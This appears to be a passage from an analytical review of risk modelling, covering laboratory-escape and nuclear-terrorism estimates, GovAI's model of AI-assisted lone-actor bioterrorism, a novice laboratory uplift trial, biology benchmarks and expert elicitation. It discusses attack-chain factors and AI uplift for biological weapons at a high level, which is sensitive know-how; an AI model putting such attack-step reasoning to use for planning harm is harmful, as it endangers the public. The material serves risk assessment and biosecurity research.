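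The accident record can't settle that dispute, because it provides a reasonably good base rate for the first step, laboratory infection, but a nearly useless one for the second, spread to other people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 11 laboratory infections in the US data for 2004 to 2010, none of which spread to anyone else. That result is compatible with a true rate of spread of up to about a quarter, so it fits both Klotz's 10% and Fouchier's 0.003%. It is also weak evidence about influenza, since none of the 11 infections involved a virus.

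The US government later commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the chance that such research in the United States would accidentally cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Although this figure covers all US laboratories together, it is lower than the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed for each one, but far above Fouchier's. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), afterwards called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

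### Nuclear terrorism

In the dispute over nuclear terrorism, the number of steps in a model matters more than any single input. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, published *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* in 2006. He started with the number of groups that might want a nuclear weapon and how often each would try to get one or the material for it. The model included four ways to do so: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on the black market, and supply by a state. A few broad steps then covered making a usable weapon and delivering it. With inputs he presented as illustrative, the model gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, or about 3.4% a year.

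John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached the opposite conclusion in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He listed 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome. If it had a 50% chance at each one, which he considered generous, it would overcome all of them less than once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, the odds would be worse than one in three billion.

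Bunn allows for several groups trying repeatedly, whereas Mueller's figures are for a single effort. This explains only part of the gap, because even 100 independent efforts at Mueller's more generous odds would give about a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one success. The compounding of 50% over 20 steps matters more. If an analyst grouped the same barriers into five stages and gave each stage 50%, the chance of success would be 3.1%. For a chain of 20 barriers to give the same result, the group would need about an 84% chance at each. Few people know enough about such barriers to say whether 50% or 84% is nearer the truth, yet the choice changes the result by a factor of more than 30,000.

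Mueller could reply that grouping barriers hides real obstacles, and that a stage containing four of them should be given much less than a 50% chance. That is fair if the barriers are separate. But groups that pass the early barriers are probably more capable than average, and a flat 50% for each barrier doesn't account for this. Bunn's broad stages avoid that mistake but give an expert little help in choosing each stage's probability.

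No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since Bunn's paper, but that does not settle the matter either. The chance of no such attack in that time would have been 50% at Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year, and almost 100% at Mueller's. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller's figure over Bunn's by only about two to one, although the figures differ by several orders of magnitude.

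### What defenders still claim for such models

Modellers rarely claim that their totals are accurate. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered their calculation as an example for others to challenge and modify, and listed five reasons why it might be too high and three why it might be too low. Because they and Fouchier published every input, readers can trace their 40-million-fold disagreement to a few specific assumptions, some of which Fouchier conceded within months. Brown and Cox complained that nobody could independently reproduce the expert judgements behind official terrorism estimates. Publishing those judgements would make them easier to check, but attackers could then use them. Anyone modelling AI misuse faces the same trade-off if a detailed chain shows which step is easiest to get through.

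Defenders also say that a chain can help to compare precautions even when its total is unreliable. In a simple product, halving the chance of a laboratory infection halves the expected deaths, whatever the chance of spread. Bunn similarly defended his model as a way to see how far better security for nuclear material would reduce the risk. Such comparisons work well for accidents, as long as a precaution against one failure doesn't make another more likely. They are less reliable for attacks, because closing one route may send the attacker to another, so the ranking of precautions can be as wrong as the total.

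## How can an AI capability be converted into expected deaths from bioterrorism?

In 2026, Anterola and colleagues thought the evidence too thin to estimate the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, but Luca Righetti of GovAI had estimated a narrow part of it in 2025. He supposed that a trial had found that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, and asked how much more likely that would make a deadly epidemic.

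His scenario concerns lone actors, by which he means one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. They make a known contagious virus and release it. The attack counts only if it causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six parameters:

Expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

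Righetti does this separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else, then adds the results. The table gives his best guesses and his rating of the evidence behind them. Where a cell has two values, the second applies if AI systems have crossed two capability thresholds, which are explained below.

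| Parameter | Evidence | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | High | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | Low | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | Medium | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalisation, per million people a year | Low | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | Low | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | High | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

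### Who could carry out an attack

The actors are people who have the relevant education and could afford to equip a laboratory. Righetti started with the roughly 435,000 new STEM graduates a year in US records. He multiplied this by 25 to include graduates from earlier years, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. The result is 23 million, which he rounded to 20 million. The same method gave about 100,000 people with biology doctorates, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

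Laboratory success is the chance that someone in the group could make the virus with proper equipment and no interference from the police. Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do at such work. Some specialists he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed. Rose and colleagues consulted 12 experts in 2024, who gave novices a 0% to 5% chance and highly skilled individuals 55% to 75%. A forecasting survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology doctorates. Righetti settled on 1% and 20%, with 90% credible intervals of 0.1% to 4% and 5% to 50%.

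People are more likely to succeed the longer they keep trying, so he also estimated how long they would persist, which he calls perseverance. It feeds into laboratory success but isn't itself one of the six factors. Drawing on terrorist case studies, the survey and (as a rough check) data on dieting and New Year's resolutions, he concluded that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. The group's success rate is then the average of each person's chance of success by the time they give up.

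In the survey, the median forecast for a STEM graduate was 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve. On those figures, 63% of all successes would come from the few who persist for at least a year. Righetti gives an invented example of how AI could change this. Of ten people, eight give up after a month, having made one attempt with a 10% chance of success. The other two stay for three months and have a 50% chance. On average, 1.8 people succeed. If AI let people do three months' work in one, all ten would have a 50% chance and five would succeed on average. So an AI system that only saved time could nearly triple the number of successes, if it helped the people who would otherwise have given up early.

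Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus in ideal conditions would also manage everything else, such as avoiding arrest. In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents succeeded. Righetti also looked at less similar crimes, including plots against US presidents, where only 2 of 32 injured their target, and elaborate heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded. He put the success rate for novices in general at about 20%, then used his judgement to raise it for the unusually capable few who get through the laboratory step.

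### Who would try

Radicalisation is the share of a group who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. Hardly any cases are known. Righetti judged from a database and a set of case studies that about two STEM graduates in 30 years might have chosen this kind of weapon if it had been feasible, which he converted to 0.01 per million people a year. He got 0.1 per million from plots to kill US presidents, which he thought might be about as common. His estimate for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

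The main text's figure for presidential plots, 32 in 400 million person-years, appears to be a mistake. An appendix gives the same 32 plots, all since the Second World War, and an average US adult population of 175 million, which makes about 14 billion person-years. That is one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, so the main text's figure is about 40 times too high.

The appendix also ends with a different overall estimate of one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the figure in Righetti's table. He gets it by averaging the rates from past incidents with a rate calculated from how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic and how often extremists act on their beliefs. The main text doesn't explain why the two estimates differ.

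Among 20 million STEM graduates, a yearly rate of 0.03 attempts per million means one attempt about every 20 months, and a rate of 0.001 per million means one every 50 years (the appendix says 25). The higher rate would have produced 18 attempts in 30 years, but Righetti counted two plausible cases. That rate can be right only if about nine attempts in ten leave no public trace.

Public records may undercount attempts at bioterrorism. For one toxin, public sources list about eight US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. US local police don't have to report every extremist plot they foil. Governments may hold better records, but outsiders can't see them. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to future attacks, because terrorists imitate one another and attacks come in waves.

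Righetti's estimate for biology doctorates is ten times higher, at 0.3 per million. He reasons that specialists are more aware of the possibility and more likely to think they would succeed. He also notes that the suspect in the deadly 2001 letter attacks in the United States was a researcher who worked on the agent used. These are sensible reasons to expect a higher rate, but we can't work out from them how much higher it should be.

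### What would follow a release

Escalation is the chance that a released virus goes on to kill at least 10,000 people. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so there is no base rate. Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that known viruses include one capable of killing that many people, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus, and an 80% chance that the outbreak would take hold despite countermeasures. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He drew mainly on private conversations with experts. He published little of the reasoning because the details could help an attacker, so readers can't check the number.

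Righetti's credible interval for escalation, 10% to 40%, also seems inconsistent with this calculation. If there is a 60% chance that no known virus would work, then there is a 60% chance that the true value is close to zero and a 40% chance that it is about 40%. The forecasters in the survey did split into two groups on this question, and he gave their answers little weight. An average of 16% is fine for calculating expected deaths, but an interval that starts at 10% leaves out the most likely case, a value near zero.

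Deaths per epidemic has a "high" evidence rating because historians and epidemiologists have good data on natural pandemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, which means that much of the average comes from extremely rare disasters. Natural pandemics are also only a proxy for deliberate ones. An attacker might pick the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, though someone trying to cause harm would probably avoid the mildest.

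### What the two thresholds change

AI would meet the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raised by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a moderately complex virus within three months. It would meet the planning threshold if attack plans that STEM graduates wrote with its help scored an average of 7 out of 9 from judges appointed by the US national security community. Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 exercise. Both results are hypothetical, and the estimates assume that nobody adds safeguards.

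Righetti asked eleven reviewers for their own estimates. The table compares his figures with their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Without AI | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, author | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, author | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
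| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti's marginal risk is thus 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about 100 billion dollars. The summary on GovAI's website gives different figures for the same scenario: a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths a year and 120 billion dollars in damages. The two probabilities match the reviewers' medians, though the website presents them as Righetti's conclusion.

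### Recomputing the result

The operational row is the first obstacle to reproducing these figures. The report's summary table labels it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but a more detailed table shows that it contains success rates. If the label were correct, biology doctorates would fail about twice as often as novices, which contradicts the text. The value for the two less trained groups also varies within the report, from 26% in the detailed tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the accompanying text.

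With 26%, the point values give the following results:

| Group | Capable people, without AI | Capable people, with AI | Annual chance of an epidemic, without AI | Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 124,000 | 1.13 million | 0.16% | 1.14% |
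| Published total | 89,000 | 981,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The probabilities are close to the published ones. With 33% they would be 0.17% and 1.4%, and with 50% they would be 0.20% and 2.0%. An exact match is unlikely because the published totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The small group of biology doctorates accounts for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, while STEM graduates account for 60% of it with AI.

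The death totals match much less closely. The point values give about 4,100 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it, twice the published figures. This is probably because 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean, whereas the published totals are medians of the simulation. Righetti calls these medians expected deaths, but an expected value is a mean, which is much higher here. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, his intervals imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000. The marginal risk would then be around 50,000 deaths a year, so on his own inputs the headline figure of 12,000 is probably too low by a factor of about four.

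Other choices raise the estimate. Only the new laboratory rate for STEM graduates follows directly from the trial result. If only that rate changed, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti explains most of the other changes in a footnote. He doubles the laboratory rate for biology doctorates because an AI system that can teach novices would probably help experts too. He doubles radicalisation in the two less trained groups because more people might try if they expected to succeed. Without the increase in radicalisation, the result would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%.

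Operational success stays the same, even though the planning threshold is meant to represent help with this step. Righetti assumes that AI makes planning easier, but that this is fully offset because the people who get through the laboratory step with AI help are less exceptional than those who manage it alone. This is plausible, but it means that the planning threshold makes no visible difference to the result.

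A further problem is that everyone in the hypothetical trial works for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would continue for three. He still adds the full 10-point gain for everyone. If the gain applied only to that third, the laboratory rate for STEM graduates would rise from 1% to about 4%, and the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%. Adding the full 10 points could still be right if AI also helped people who give up sooner, or if it made people less likely to give up.

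The radicalisation rate matters even more. If we use the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million for everyone without a biology doctorate, and again double it in the AI case, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.12% to only 0.28%, a little more than a doubling instead of a sevenfold increase. AI would still make about a million more people capable of causing an epidemic, but hardly any of them would want to.

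Righetti's own tests suggest the same interaction. Raising only the laboratory rate of STEM graduates to 10% keeps deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their radicalisation rate to 1 per million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both takes deaths above 100,000. He attributes the width of his intervals mainly to radicalisation among biology doctorates and to the deadliest epidemics. For biology doctorates, the stated ranges for radicalisation and deaths account for about three-quarters of the total spread on a logarithmic scale, assuming independent errors, so a better laboratory trial would leave most of the uncertainty.

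### How far the reviewers agree

The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. Each reviewer gave a range for every parameter, saw the overall estimate the model calculated from those ranges, and could then give a different one. Afterwards, the reviewers read a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

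The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft with his estimates and arguments before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% interval doesn't overlap with another's, so at least one of the intervals must miss the true value. The median reviewer's range widens along the chain, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a thousand for deaths.

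The six experts on their own estimated a much smaller effect on deaths. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, while their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Expected deaths should also have tripled, because the scenario leaves deaths per epidemic unchanged. This mismatch can arise because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. The marginal risk is 2,000 deaths a year by the experts' figures and 12,000 by Righetti's, a sixfold difference, although he describes the estimates as similar.

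### What the scenario leaves out

Righetti chose lone actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He chose contagious viruses because other biological weapons rarely kill on the same scale. According to one review he cites, most bioterrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 used non-contagious agents, and the death toll was nine.

The model therefore excludes states, organised groups, non-contagious agents, theft and accidental release. It also excludes attacks that kill fewer than 10,000 people. Righetti accepts that a well-funded group might kill as many people with a non-contagious agent as a pandemic would. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach the thresholds, but uncertainty about radicalisation means the figure for lone actors could itself be too high.

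He also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps identify a virus that is more likely to spread widely. He raises escalation to 30% and deaths per epidemic to 10 million, which brings the published total to 52,000 deaths a year. The model has almost no data for this case. Most of the increase comes from the change in deaths per epidemic, which is a judgement about viruses that nobody has found yet.

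### An earlier chain built from trial scores

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, uses a shorter method to get from test results to deaths. He describes each risk as a scenario, a probability and a consequence, then compares it with the same scenario when the attacker also has AI. He calculates the probability by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, from the initial idea to delivery.

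To try this out, Walsh used data from an OpenAI trial with 100 participants. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. They answered questions on five stages of a biological attack, and experts scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities of success, drew from their distributions 10,000 times and multiplied the five probabilities each time. With an assumed 100,000 deaths per successful attack, he got 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

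The difference of 1,200 deaths comes from modest gains that compound, equivalent to the chance of success at every step rising from about 35% to 44%. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A score for a written answer is also a poor substitute for the chance of carrying out the step, as Walsh acknowledges when he distinguishes making a plan from executing it. His model doesn't include the number of attackers or how often they try, so his results are deaths per attempt and can't be compared with Righetti's annual figures. Righetti's radicalisation rate is weakly supported, but annual risk can't be calculated without some such rate.

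Walsh recommends assuming that an attack would have the same consequences with or without AI until someone shows that AI can produce designs that conventional methods cannot. He adds that a more severe disease might provoke a stronger public health response, which would offset some of the harm. Righetti keeps deaths per epidemic constant for his first two thresholds but quadruples them for the third, so Walsh's objection applies to the 52,000 figure but not the 14,000 one.

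Researchers could settle part of this by testing AI designs in a laboratory. Walsh argues that nobody should create agents predicted to be highly dangerous just to test the predictions, since a small mistake could start an outbreak. He suggests looking for safer proxy measurements, but doubts that specialists would easily agree on which ones are good enough.

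## What can experiments and benchmarks tell a biological risk model?

Tests of AI systems provide evidence about only two of the six factors in Righetti's model. A trial can count how many people complete laboratory work with and without AI, which is evidence about laboratory success. Experts can score attack plans, which is weaker evidence about operational success. No test of an AI system measures the other four factors, such as how many people would want to attempt an attack.

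Righetti had no published laboratory trial to draw on in 2025, but he has since helped to run one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.) The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use AI systems as well. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Participants received a goal and a list of supplies, and had to work out the method themselves.

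The AI group could use the leading systems of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. The systems ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

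AI did seem to help participants make progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

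### What the null result excludes

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect, especially when few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With a true baseline of 6.6%, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) only 36% of the time, and a tripling (to about 17%) 73% of the time.

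The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. That interval excludes the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least for these systems and tasks. But expressed as a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate.

A risk model's result depends heavily on which of these limits the analyst uses. Righetti's baseline for STEM graduates is 1%, not 6.6%, so the analyst has to decide how to apply the trial result to his model. The table uses the point values from his model and changes only STEM graduates' laboratory success.

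| Assumed effect of AI | Laboratory success | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.16% |
| Trial's estimate for a typical task (×1.42) | 1.4% | 0.18% |
| Trial's upper limit as a multiple (×2.62) | 2.6% | 0.21% |
| Trial's upper limit in points (+6.9) | 7.9% | 0.38% |
| Righetti's threshold (+10 points) | 11% | 0.47% |

Righetti's baseline may be lower because of obstacles that the trial left out. If AI doesn't help with those obstacles, the multiple is probably the better choice, because they would shrink the gain in percentage points along with the baseline. If AI does help with them, the true multiple could be higher than anything the trial measured. The trial also gave people 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, whereas Righetti's threshold allows three months.

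An analyst modelling the laboratory work step by step can't simply multiply the results for individual tasks. The published figures imply that about 18% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group produced the harmless virus, a ratio of 1.5. But participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce the virus, so this ratio already includes AI's help with the earlier task. Among those who had grown cells, the rates were about 26% and 21%, a ratio of 1.2. Similarly, applying the pooled estimate of 1.42 to each of the three core tasks would give a 2.9-fold increase, but the same statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold increase for the core sequence.

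The novices' success rate without AI may be more useful than the comparison with those who had it. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Righetti writes that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and that the results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

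### Why benchmark scores run ahead of laboratory results

AI systems of the same generation look much more capable on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology, many with images. Each question requires the test-taker to identify every correct statement in a list, which helps explain why even experts get low scores. Experts got 21% of the text-only questions right, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer AI system. OpenAI's o3, one of the systems in the laboratory trial, outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The Beam report cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

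Novices also gain much more from AI when they work on a screen than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI systems, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were largely the same ones that Hong and colleagues used. Yet the bottom of the interval for accuracy on screen is just above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

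Part of the difference comes from the users. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI systems working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts who write test questions, may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong.

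AI systems may increasingly be able to do without skilled users. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems carry out multi-step biology tasks with software tools, reports that the leading systems match or exceed human experts. It also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and successfully ran a procedure for joining pieces of DNA on a laboratory robot. One success is not enough to estimate how often such work would succeed, but the robot bypassed the manual skills that the novices had to learn.

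A benchmark score can therefore serve as a key risk indicator only if someone can link it to success in the laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, systems that had beaten most virologists on written tests produced no measurable rise in completed workflows. One trial can't show how laboratory success changes as scores rise further. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to track new systems in between. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, similar to the cost of developing some leading biology benchmarks, but four new frontier systems came out while it was running. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer systems.

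### Attack plans and developers' own trials

Operational success is harder to test because researchers cannot ask people to carry out attacks. Instead, they ask people to write plans and have experts score them. In an early example, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, randomly assigned teams drawn from 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher.

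RAND did not name the chatbots. Some refused requests, so the scores partly reflect their safeguards. We can infer little about current systems from the finding, but the exercise still matters because the planning threshold in GovAI's report relies on a similar panel of judges.

AI developers have run similar trials, and the uplift they report seems to grow over time. OpenAI's 2024 trial, whose scores Walsh used, found no significant uplift from GPT-4. That year Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company didn't publish the sample size or say whether the result was statistically significant. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic later found notable uplift from Claude Opus 4 on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety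 measures to that system. They add that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document a developer publishes about a system's safety tests), Anthropic reported a trial with biologists. Participants with doctorates scored 0.64 with the system's help and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the judges did not consider even the best plans fully viable. Like the scores Walsh used, these can't be treated as probabilities, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

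The expert trials deserve more attention than their size suggests, because people with biology doctorates account for most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model. Doubling only their laboratory success would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.28%, a bigger increase than multiplying STEM graduates' success by 2.62 would cause. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a written virus-reconstruction task when they had help from Claude Opus 4.5. This is similar to the doubling Righetti assumes, but there seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps experts in the laboratory. Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

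### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice or by watching others and struggle to put into words. If a lack of it is the main obstacle to making a virus, a chatbot that answers questions correctly might barely change how often people succeed in the laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence available in 2024 and found that it did not support the claim that AI systems at the time significantly increased biological risk. Studies that compared chatbots with the internet had found no statistically significant uplift. They also argue that access to information is only an early step toward an attack, because an attacker still needs specialist training, equipment and materials. They recommend studying every step and say their findings shouldn't be taken as a dismissal of future risk.

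In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They identify the elements of a technical project that an AI system can describe in words, drawing on the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb and on past efforts to write down how to make viruses. They then questioned three 2024 systems (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that AI systems can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

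In a review written a year earlier, Peppin and colleagues criticised a study for not checking what its participants could have found on the internet. Similarly, accurate answers from a chatbot don't show whether users could have found the same information online, or whether a novice could follow the instructions. Brent and McKelvey answer reviews of this kind by arguing that inadequate tests can create a false sense of security. A few early studies found no uplift, but that is weak evidence of safety if they were small or tested the wrong things.

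The bomb-maker shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work, but a risk model needs an estimate of how many people fail for each one who succeeds. In the laboratory trial, more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This fits Brent and McKelvey's view that people can acquire such skills without a mentor. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, which suggests that people learn manual skills better from a demonstration than from text.

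The DNA-assembly task points to a different obstacle. The AI systems often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies, and participants with AI were no more likely than those without it to request the right ones. Choosing them depends on information that can be written down rather than on manual skill, so better AI systems could remove this obstacle. The null result could therefore become outdated quickly if such errors caused much of it, but it should hold up for longer if manual skill was the main obstacle.

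Part of the dispute may also come from using "tacit knowledge" to mean both unpublished knowledge, which an AI system can pass on in words, and the ability to do the work by hand. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test that measures only the first, with questions that only people who have worked in the field should be able to answer. All the AI systems tested scored above 63%, the level of a strong individual expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that the role of tacit knowledge makes AI uplift in biology hard to quantify.

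### From completing tasks to carrying out an attack

Success in the trial required much less than an attack would. Participants had a working laboratory and an inventory of supplies, could work openly, and got test results within a day showing whether they had assembled the DNA correctly. Some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and because the tasks were separate, nobody had to use the product of one stage to start the next. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up somewhere to work and avoid the attention of suppliers or the police, and might not find out why an attempt had failed.

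An analyst who lowered the laboratory success rate for all of these obstacles would count some of them twice, because Righetti's model already includes obstacles such as avoiding arrest in its figure for operational success. The simplified and disconnected tasks, however, are a reason to lower the laboratory rate.

Other features of the trial could make it underestimate what a real attacker could do. Participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions or ask another person for help. Someone with a strong motive might spend months learning to use AI well, or work with others who have complementary skills. Third parties may also build better tools on top of an AI system after its release. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

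Persistence is especially hard to test this way. The researchers paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the trial, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti expects most attackers to give up early, so AI could also raise the number who succeed by saving them time or making early progress more encouraging. Paying everyone to attend would largely hide that effect.

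## Who can supply the missing probabilities, and can their judgement be checked?

When no trial can measure a factor, an analyst has to ask a specialist, a superforecaster or, more recently, an AI system to estimate it. Structured procedures can remove some common faults from these estimates. Checking the estimates is harder, because most of the events they concern have never happened.

### The IDEA procedure

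SaferAI's cyber experts followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds.

IDEA also starts with private estimates. To curb overconfidence, Murray and colleagues ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them, but don't have to agree. The discussion should bring out evidence that only some of them knew about and show whether they all understood the question the same way. Each expert then gives a revised estimate, and the analyst combines these with a formula.

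The formula used to combine experts' estimates can greatly change the result. If four experts put a probability at 1%, 2%, 4% and 40%, the mean is about 12% and the median is 3%. The highest estimate dominates the mean, while the median ignores how far that estimate is from the rest, although the expert who gave it may be the only one who has noticed something important.

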